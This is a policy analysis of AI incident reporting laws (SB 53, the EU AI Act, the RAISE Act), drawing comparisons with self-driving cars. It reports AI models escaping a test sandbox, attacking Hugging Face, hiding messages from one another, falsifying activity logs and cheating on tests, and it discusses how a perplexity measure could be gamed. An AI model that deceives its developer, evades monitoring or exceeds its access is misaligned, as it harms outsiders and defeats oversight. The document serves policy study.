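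The databases keep records of failures that people would otherwise forget, and they often gather several accounts of the same event. In mid-2023, for example, volunteers recorded a case in which an eating-disorder charity's chatbot reportedly gave harmful diet advice. A developer planning a health chatbot could find that case and test for the same mistake.

Counts from the databases are much less informative. In the same weeks, volunteers submitted an item on the federal investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which then involved more than 736 reported crashes. One entry can therefore cover a single chatbot or hundreds of collisions. The two databases also define harm differently, so researchers cannot easily combine them. A rise in entries may reflect only more interest from journalists.

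Because the record depends on the news, it can include events that were not AI failures and leave out near misses. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that filed Coxon's resignation as an AI incident or hazard (*Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks*, 2026), although no AI system had failed. Kolt and colleagues point out that the AI Incident Database and similar projects do not track near misses or vulnerabilities. If OpenAI had listened to its testers and cancelled the GPT-4o update, it would have had a useful near miss to study, but the volunteers would probably never have heard of it.

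## The first duties to report frontier AI incidents

Volunteers can collect only the failures that somebody makes public. To uncover some of the others, California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. The act took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first American law of its kind. It requires companies to publish safety plans and report certain failures, but does not limit what they may build or release. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes its purpose as producing evidence for later laws. The act resembles the combination of free use and compulsory records that did best in the invented example of regimes A and B.

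### Who must do what under SB 53

The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to *frontier developers*, which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. President Biden's order used the same threshold. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue.

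Large developers have the most duties. Each must publish a safety framework that covers topics including how it decides that a model is dangerous, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects model weights. If it materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why. It must also follow the framework, so a once-voluntary promise now binds the company until it publishes a change.

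The California State Assembly noted in its analysis of the bill that the act sets no particular standards for these disclosures. That gives companies a reason to be vague, because a promise of "appropriate safeguards" is much harder to break than a promise to stop training when a model passes a named test.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk tests and their results. A system card can serve as this summary. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

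The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For the smallest company in the "large" group, that is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the act sets no fine if they don't.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a *critical safety incident* to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The act lists four kinds of incident:

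- Someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

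A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of several listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, evading human control, or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

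Deception by a model is the only kind of incident that a company may have to report before anyone is harmed. Suppose a spy copies the weights of a frontier model, and the company discovers the theft the next morning. The company owes Cal OES no report, because nobody has been hurt and the model has deceived nobody, even though the thief can now run the model with its safeguards removed. If the theft leads to someone's injury six months later, the company must report it, but too late for the report to serve as an early warning.

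Suppose a model doing routine programming inside the company copies some passwords and falsifies its activity log to hide this. An engineer notices within an hour and stops it. This near miss could be reportable as deception, but the company must first decide whether it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. One company might reason that a model able to falsify logs could hide something far worse, while another might decide that copying a few passwords does far less harm than $1 billion in damage. California's old definition of a disengagement left a similar judgment to self-driving car companies.

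The exception for tests is reasonable. Developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour to study it, and a duty to report every instance would overwhelm officials with paperwork and discourage hard tests.

### Why the Hugging Face intrusion was not reportable

SB 53 had been in force for less than seven months when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. The models escaped their sandbox through a previously unknown flaw. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that copies of the models, working as agents, left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 700 of them joined the attack.

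On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. According to KQED, this was because the hack did not kill or injure anyone or cause a catastrophe, and because the act excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

Most of the definition clearly doesn't apply because no one was injured. The act lists a cyberattack without human oversight as dangerous conduct, but this one caused far less than $1 billion in damage. It is less clear whether the exclusion for evaluations applies. It covers only a test "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. On that reading, the faked logs could have made the incident reportable if they also showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The evaluation group METR published its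 findings about the logs in late August, after Snow had testified.

Cal OES later told Mission Local that the act was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a fair account of the act, but an attack by a company's own models on another company is a much stronger candidate for mandatory reporting than an ordinary break-in.

The public learned about the failure because OpenAI chose to disclose it and to admit investigators from METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI let them examine only activity from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards and response had worked. The NTSB accepted no such limits when it investigated Uber. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar escapes, and none triggered SB 53 either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the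 AI law it once fought*.

### What has become public

No incident report filed under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026. It is hard to infer from this how many companies have filed, because the act exempts the reports from California's public records law. Even Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had already argued that the act had no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

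From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must give the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. There are so few large developers that even a general description of a model might identify its maker, so Cal OES may have to leave out the details that engineers at other developers most need. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. If the summary counts only one or two incidents, the reason is more likely to be a narrow definition of an incident than an improvement in safety.

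The reports may contain little to learn from. A developer must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The sample report form in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* also covers the model's name and version, how independently it was acting, what tools it could use and what may have contributed to the failure. Under SB 53, a developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but does not have to. Cruise's experience suggests that making updates optional is a weakness, because the company disclosed the dragging to NHTSA only in a compulsory 30-day update.

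Employees are another possible source. The act forbids developers from punishing a *covered employee* for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send employees who use it monthly updates on the investigation. But the act covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed this group. An engineer outside it who noticed a falsified log could still report a violation under California's general whistleblower law, but would lack the new protection for reporting a danger that broke no law. The new protection also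 doesn't cover talking to journalists, as Coxon and Robinson did.

In August, the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into OpenAI over the intrusion, and it served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta sued in mid-November, accusing OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The suit calls the company a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is a much older kind of claim than anything in SB 53, and a state can bring it without showing that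 a company missed a reporting deadline. The case may reveal what OpenAI knew in May, which the invited investigators had agreed not to pursue.

### Seven design choices

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. They describe any reporting system by seven choices its designers make. The last column of the table shows these choices for SB 53.

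| Design choice | Options | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Safety learning or accountability | Some of each |
| Who reports to whom | Companies, employees, users, the public, governments | Developers and the public to Cal OES; covered employees to the attorney general, among others |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety, and security if stolen weights lead to injury |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, exposure to a hazard, near miss or harm | Harm, plus near misses that involve deception |
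| Enforcement | Compulsory or voluntary | Compulsory for frontier models, voluntary for others |
| Identity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What follows a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Yearly summary and possible sharing with other agencies; no automatic audit |

Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because a company that expects a fine has less reason to volunteer information. SB 53 has this problem because a developer that reports a near miss may reveal that it broke its own safety framework, which can bring a $1 million fine. Cal OES, an emergency agency, cannot impose the fine, but it may pass reports to other state agencies, and the act contains no guarantee that a report won't be used against the company that filed it.

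Aviation separates the two goals. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System on the FAA's behalf, and the system has collected more than two million reports since 1975. A similar system may not work for AI. When American railways set one up, also under NASA, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim expect competition to make AI developers reluctant too. Unions also help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes, and AI companies have almost no unions.

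Covering near misses so narrowly could greatly limit learning. Wei and Heim cite a healthcare estimate of up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. If the ratio in AI were that high, which nobody has measured, a duty to report only harm would leave out more than 99 percent of the events worth studying.

They also cite evidence that details of a definition change what companies do. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also stolen the key. Kesari found in 2023 that consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1 percent in states that closed this loophole. Requiring companies to report breaches to attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1 percent on average, possibly because it deterred careless practices. Data breaches differ from AI failures, but these results are some of the better evidence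 for the incentive hypothesis because they measure harm to the public, not just the number of reports.

### The European Union and New York

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU AI Office, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). "Systemic risk" is the Act's term for the most capable models, and the EU presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies that only use such models do not have this duty.

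The EU definition of a serious incident also requires harm, but far less of it. One death, serious damage to one person's health or serious harm to property is enough. The Hugging Face intrusion comes closer to this definition than to California's, though lawyers could dispute whether the damage was serious. The act requires reports "without undue delay", and the EU's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Under the act's timetable, the duty has applied since August 2025 and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

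New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025. According to her office, the act requires large developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also passed a law that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

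| | California, SB 53 | EU, Article 55 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death, injury or catastrophe, or dangerous deception of the developer | Serious harm to people, property, infrastructure, rights or the environment | Safety incidents, under a framework similar to California's |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | 72 hours |
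| Recipient | Cal OES, or another suitable authority for the 24-hour report | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Publication | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | No duty to publish each report | Yearly reports by the new office |
| Exposure data | None required with incident reports | None required with incident reports | None in the announced reporting duty |

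The last row shows a gap that also exists in NHTSA's crash-reporting order. AI companies already count queries for billing and planning, so they could easily add a yearly total to their reports. The total would still be a crude measure, because an agent that works alone for a day can do more damage than a chatbot that answers one question.

### Proposals to go further

OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Two years earlier, OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required yearly outside audits and the means to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that it would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. Nobody can check his claim now, but an auditor would at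 least have had a reason to ask how OpenAI isolated its tests.

In November Newsom published recommendations that would restore much of what the veto had removed. The state would set minimum standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, widen incident reporting and be able to order an emergency shutdown. It could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input. Legislators would still have to pass these recommendations into law. Newsom had recently signed two narrower acts, which set up a framework for independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors.

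A federal law could strengthen these state duties or remove them. SB 53 lets Cal OES accept reports under a federal scheme that is at least as strict, but the act does not apply where federal law overrides it. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

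The burden of proof matters because the developer holds most of the evidence. Officials with only a short incident report would struggle to prove in court that a catastrophe was imminent. But a court hearing would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, which had become a concern by mid-2026, when officials were restricting some models case by case.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a stronger plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would make risk assessments and outside testing compulsory, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Evaluators inside a company could see near misses that fall below the reporting threshold, which would fill one of the largest gaps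 in SB 53.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The charge is that large companies favour rules they can afford and smaller rivals cannot. It is somewhat persuasive against compulsory testing and waiting periods, which take money and time. Anthropic would also help to shape the rules it has to follow. The charge is much less persuasive against incident reporting, because NHTSA's crash-reporting order is only a modest burden and SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

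### Pacing development by perplexity

On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Such an agreement needs a way to measure ability. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

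To calculate perplexity, an evaluator gives the model a passage and records the probability it assigned to each word that came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). For three words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. The model's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to a choice among four equally likely words, and a better predictor would score lower. Perplexity is attractive because a computer can calculate it for any model on the same text, without anyone judging what counts as an incident or a dangerous skill.

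Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, arguing that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also argued that limiting perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether it succeeds at tasks. A company that had reached its perplexity limit could keep training its model to write software or run experiments, and the model could become far more capable without getting better at predicting text.

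A developer could easily cheat by blending random guesses into the model's predictions during the measurement and removing them afterwards. If a model gives every correct word a probability of 0.8, its perplexity is 1.25. Adding enough guessing to halve those probabilities would double the perplexity to 2.5. Evaluators with full access to the model might catch this, but would find it much harder to stop a company from shifting its effort to reinforcement learning. Disengagement counts for self-driving cars had a similar weakness.

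Kaplan works for Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but the objections are about how the measure works and don't depend on trust in Anthropic. Kaplan also published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. Even an honestly reported perplexity score could not replace incident reports, because it measures one ability of a model and not whether the company can contain the model.

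## How far the lessons of cars and drones apply to frontier AI

People who argue about AI laws often cite self-driving cars but draw opposite lessons from them. Some think slow legislation kept safer cars off the road and that lawmakers are about to repeat the mistake with AI. Others think weak oversight let companies test unsafe software on the public and that AI companies are now doing the same.

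### The argument that delay cost lives

Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, two policy researchers who favour light regulation, argue against delay in R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*. In 2017 Congress considered two bills, the SELF DRIVE Act and the AV START Act, which would have created a federal framework for judging automated cars and overridden some state rules. Both failed. From 2018 to 2024 more than 278,000 people died on American roads. Frazier and Thierer believe that earlier use of automated cars would have prevented many of those deaths, though they do not blame the bills' opponents for all of them.

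They write that the bills failed despite clear evidence that automated cars were safer than the average human driver, but in 2017 there was little such evidence. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and nobody could yet tell from crash counts which company was safer. Waymo's convincing figures come from a driverless service that grew large only after 2023.

The number of lives at stake by 2024 was also far below 278,000. Suppose the two bills had led to 27 billion miles of automated driving, a hundred times Waymo's total to June 2026, in cars that caused 80 percent fewer deaths than human drivers. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about 295 deaths over that distance, so the cars would have saved about 240 lives, less than a thousandth of 278,000.

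Most of the harm from delay would come later, once the cars were common. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, argues that automated cars could save tens of thousands of lives each year. The failure of the bills did great harm if they would have brought that forward by even a year, but it is doubtful that they would have. Even without them, a developer could build a car that met the existing federal standards and drive it in Arizona or Florida with no testing permit. Frazier and Thierer complain that only ten cities have authorised automated cars, but Florida cities have nothing to authorise because the state forbids them to add requirements. Engineering and cost probably held the cars back more than the lack of a federal law did.

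Frazier and Thierer also hold that "real-world results, not speculative fears, must dictate governance". That is a good principle, but it requires someone to record the results. Waymo's favourable comparison uses the crashes it must report to NHTSA, so mandatory reporting supplied some of the best evidence for Frazier and Thierer's own case.

For AI, they want Congress to begin by barring states from regulating the training, evaluation and launch of leading models. They count more than 1,500 pending AI proposals across the country and fear that conflicting rules will delay useful products. The fear is reasonable for a product that companies sell in every state. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, replies that states have a moral duty to protect their citizens unless Congress acts.

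If Congress blocked state AI laws before passing its own rules, AI would be in roughly the same position as hobby drones between 2012 and 2018, when the FAA could not respond to new dangers until Congress changed the law. Blocking state laws would also cut off a source of evidence. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which early laws may entrench bad policies and late ones may leave society exposed. They see California's SB 53 as a partial way out.

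### Warnings from automated cars

Missy Cummings, an automation researcher, draws the opposite lesson in her 2023 IEEE Spectrum essay, *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, where she takes five warnings about AI from failures of automated cars. In 2016, weeks before Joshua Brown died in his Tesla, she had asked the Senate to regulate AI in vehicles. She agreed to join NHTSA in late 2021 and became its senior safety adviser.

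| Warning | Example from cars | Fit with AI models in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers' mistakes replace drivers' mistakes | Faulty software drove a Pony.ai car into a sign | Good: OpenAI's own training changes made GPT-4o flatter its users |
| Failures are hard to predict | Cars brake for no obvious reason; by May 2022 NHTSA had 758 complaints about two Tesla models | Good: OpenAI did not expect its models to escape a closed test |
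| Software guesses, and lacks judgment when it is unsure | A Cruise car stopped halfway through a left turn and another car hit it | Weaker than in 2023, because models are far more capable |
| Models go out of date | A Cruise car misjudged where an articulated bus ended and ran into it | Partial: models can look up recent facts, but old safety tests may miss new abilities |
| Failures affect whole systems | Twenty Cruise cars lost their connection and blocked traffic | Good: many organisations depend on the same few models |

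Cummings's 2023 comparison of language models and self-driving cars is dated. She wrote that a language model "may give you nonsense" while a self-driving car can kill you. Since then models have made striking advances in mathematics and coding, and the ones that broke into Hugging Face were dangerous because they were good at hacking. Her evidence on cars is also dated. She put their rate of rear-end collisions at about twice that of human drivers. Waymo now has about half as many front-to-rear injury crashes as human drivers would, though the two figures may not count the same crashes.

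Her recommendations do not depend on AI being incompetent. She opposes a ban or even a pause, and wants agencies to set operating limits, issue permits and hire people who understand the technology. The hiring may matter most, because an AI permit would achieve little unless somebody at the agency knew what to ask. California's permit did not lead officials to the faults in Uber's software. Operating limits are harder to apply to AI than to cars, because a regulator can confine a car to certain streets, speeds and weather, but people use a general-purpose model for almost anything.

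More recently, *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) argues for oversight before release. It points out that badly designed AI experiments led to attacks on government websites in Australia and the United States and on Hugging Face. In the Hugging Face case, according to the paper, OpenAI's researchers left the models unmonitored, with all the time and computing power they needed to keep trying to break out. MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the writing of scientific protocols for such research.

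MacCarthy and Beier's main premise, that a model can harm outsiders before anyone releases it, is now a documented fact. Uber's unfinished car had also harmed an outsider, in Tempe. Their argument that every company presses ahead because a rival might otherwise win permanently is weaker. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed safety tests. But a company gives up less by shelving one release than by halting research, so the example weakens their argument only slightly. MacCarthy and Beier also concede that a sufficiently powerful model might escape from the best sandbox anyone can build, so protocols could make escapes rarer without ending them.

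### The law that already covered cars

Some law always applied to self-driving cars. When Uber refused to get a testing permit, California could revoke its cars' registrations, because every car on a public road must be registered. Much less existing law of this kind applies to AI.

| Legal tool | Self-driving cars | Frontier AI in the United States, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | NHTSA can order one for a safety defect | No general recall power; officials have restricted particular models case by case |
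| Independent investigators | The NTSB | None; Congress has a bill to create a review board |
| Licences | Drivers need a licence and cars need registration | No general licence to train, release or use a model |
| Injury suits | Available | Available, but the cause of an injury is often harder to prove |
| Compulsory incident reports | Federal order since 2021 | California since January 2026; no general federal duty |

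This difference weakens the case for leaving AI alone. The public learned many of the lessons about cars from company information revealed by investigators and recall notices. Without them, outsiders would have learned much less from a permissive period.

The inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion shows how an investigation works when there is no equivalent of the NTSB. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate, and they relied on AI to do the work, using an estimated $400,000 in OpenAI credits, according to *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026). The researchers warned that this reliance on AI could weaken the investigation. One danger is that a model might overlook or excuse misbehaviour by a similar model.

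Dixon and Frase recommended an independent agency to investigate AI incidents in March 2024, partly because transport boards had been good at finding root causes. More than two and a half years later, a bipartisan bill proposed a federal board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Another proposal would require developers to tell the government about their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, 2026, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*).

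A recall power matters more when a company disagrees with officials about whether a fault exists, as Tesla did over Autopilot, than when the developer already wants to fix it. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o in about five days without being ordered to.

### Harm without a crash site

Waymo's cars have roughly three injury crashes a week, and each one leaves physical damage and people who know it happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 million people use a chatbot each week and that it gives one in a million of them advice that makes an illness worse. It would harm about 500 people a week, scattered across many countries. Each case would look like an ordinary illness, and most doctors would never ask what the patient had read.

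Lawsuits are less useful against this kind of harm, because each victim has to show that the advice caused the injury. The European Union proposed a directive on AI liability but abandoned it in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note.

Many AI developers store users' conversations, so once they know what a failure looks like, they can search for similar ones. This may make it easier for AI developers than for carmakers to learn from their own failures, even though it is harder for the public to learn from them. Voluntary reporting is unlikely to close the gap between what firms and the public learn. Dixon and Frase found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

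Crash counts are also useful because human drivers crash at a roughly known rate. Some uses of AI have a similar baseline, as when a hospital compares how many tumours an AI system misses with how many radiologists miss. But there is no comparable human rate for a model that escapes from a test and attacks another company. In such cases, Frazier and Thierer's argument that the machine is safer than the human can't be made, and a regulator would have nothing on which to base a maximum failure rate.

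Electricity and water supply fall in between, since a utility could compare its power cuts before and after it adopted AI. AI is rapidly becoming integral to American infrastructure, and Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that adoption is moving faster than the ability to guard against the risks. One of those risks comes from many utilities depending on the same model, and a simple average of power cuts could miss it.

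### One fault in every copy

Suppose that 1,000 utilities each have a 1 percent chance of an AI failure on any given day. If each has its own system and the failures are independent, about ten utilities will fail on a typical day, and more than 30 will almost never fail on the same day. If they all use one model that fails everywhere at once, the average is still ten a day, but all 1,000 fail together on three or four days a year and none fail on the other days. Neighbouring utilities can help each other when only a few fail, but not when they all fail at once.

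Robotaxi fleets have a milder form of this problem, because every car runs much the same software, while human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately. With both cars and chatbots, the company can send out a repair the same way it sent out a bad update. This is a reason to favour learning from use, if the company controls every copy.

A developer loses control of a model when it publishes the weights. Anyone can then download and keep a copy, so the developer can issue a corrected version but cannot withdraw the old one. Tesla could at least count the cars that had installed its Autopilot update, but a developer that has published weights may not know who has them.

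Hobby drones are a closer comparison than cars in this respect. Officials struggled to warn or trace drone pilots they could not identify, and someone running a downloaded model can be just as anonymous. A rule like Remote ID would be hard to enforce for downloaded models because users could remove any identifying signal from the software.

Publishing a model's weights also helps safety learning, because outside researchers can test the model without an invitation. This matters when developers decide what most evaluators may see. But publication can't be reversed, so it makes sense to do the outside testing first.

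### Why waiting for a catastrophe teaches too little

The crash in Tempe killed one woman, and Uber and its rivals could still learn from it. Learning from accidents is tolerable only if society survives the first serious one well enough to apply what it learned.

Suppose the present way of developing AI would cause a worldwide catastrophe once every 50 years on average, a rate r of 0.02 a year. By the 3/r rule from Waymo's case, it would take about 150 years without a catastrophe to show with 95 percent confidence that the risk is lower.

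| Average time between catastrophes | Quiet years needed to show a lower risk | Chance of four quiet years anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 60 | 82% |
| 50 years | 150 | 92% |
| 100 years | 300 | 96% |

By December 2026 ChatGPT had been public for four years. Four years without a catastrophe rule out, at the same level of confidence, only rates higher than one catastrophe every 16 months. Someone who first thought that a rate of one catastrophe every 50 years and a rate of one every 500 years were equally likely should still give the higher rate a 48 percent chance after those four years.

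Waymo collected evidence faster by running thousands of cars at once. AI developers cannot do this for a worldwide catastrophe, because there is only one world to observe. Counting queries instead of years does not help. If use grows tenfold, developers can observe ten times as many queries each year, but the risk per query must be ten times lower to keep the annual risk the same. The models also keep changing, so years without a catastrophe from a weak model are poor evidence about a stronger one.

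The threat of lawsuits is also a weaker deterrent for frontier AI. Kierans and colleagues compare AI with nuclear power, where an accident could cost more than the whole industry could pay. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the American nuclear industry's liability at the most insurance it can obtain. The cap helps victims get paid quickly but does not limit the damage. An AI company cannot lose more than it owns, so liability for damage beyond that amount gives it no further reason to be careful.

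Frazier and Thierer cite the writer J. Storrs Hall's claim that overregulation "clobbered the learning curve" for nuclear power, which is the experience hypothesis applied to reactors. But Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that its governance encouraged people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge" while formal procedures continued. Experience with more reactors would not have helped there, because people were ignoring what they already knew.

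### Near misses, testing and resilience

Supporters of learning from experience can reply that engineers can learn about the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. A disaster often takes several failures in a row, and the early ones may happen often enough for engineers to measure their frequency. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that models escape from test environments 20 times a year. One escape in ten goes unnoticed for a day, one in 50 of those reaches a system that could do enormous harm, and the last safeguards fail one time in 20. Multiplying these gives 0.002 catastrophes a year, or one every 500 years, and engineers could improve each estimate before any catastrophe occurred.

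The calculation's weak point is its assumption that each safeguard fails independently. A model that can hide an escape may also be good at defeating the later safeguards. If the last two chances were one in five each, the same calculation would give a catastrophe every 12 or 13 years.

There are many near misses to study. MacCarthy and Beier cite a report that companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their AI experiments had gone wrong. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), METR's president described patterns across the industry and ways to anticipate future incidents.

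Companies still have to act on the warnings. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes using a message board to cheat on their test. An OpenAI team had noticed an agent doing something similar in late May, and the company missed several chances to detect the activity. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to an AI takeover, and she was not sure that such a clear warning would come before it was too late. Her estimate is an impression that nobody can check, but her doubt about the timing is a serious objection to relying on near misses alone.

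Testing before release lets engineers stage rare situations. But models can sometimes recognise a test and may behave better during it. OpenAI's test of hacking ability also caused the very harm that testing should prevent, so the evidence from testing is worth having only if the test environment can contain the model.

Resilience instead makes an accident smaller, so that people can recover and learn from it. For instance, a power company might keep manual controls and have its staff practise using them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for a broad set of defences, with model alignment as only one of them, and call resilience the most neglected. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that governments should make reducing uncertainty a leading policy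 goal. They also warned that drastic measures against superintelligence would do more harm than good if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies.

Like Frazier and Thierer, Kapoor and colleagues are impatient with people who resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. They also expect AI to transform society only as fast as people and organisations can change. If they are right, society should see many small failures before a very large one. AI that automated AI research could shorten this period of small failures. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously, but in their first tests AI agents could not yet do open-ended research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers the agents wrote.

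Slow adoption protects people mainly against accidents that begin when customers use a system. It could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test. Hugging Face contained the intrusion with its own defences, but a small hospital or water company might not have been able to.
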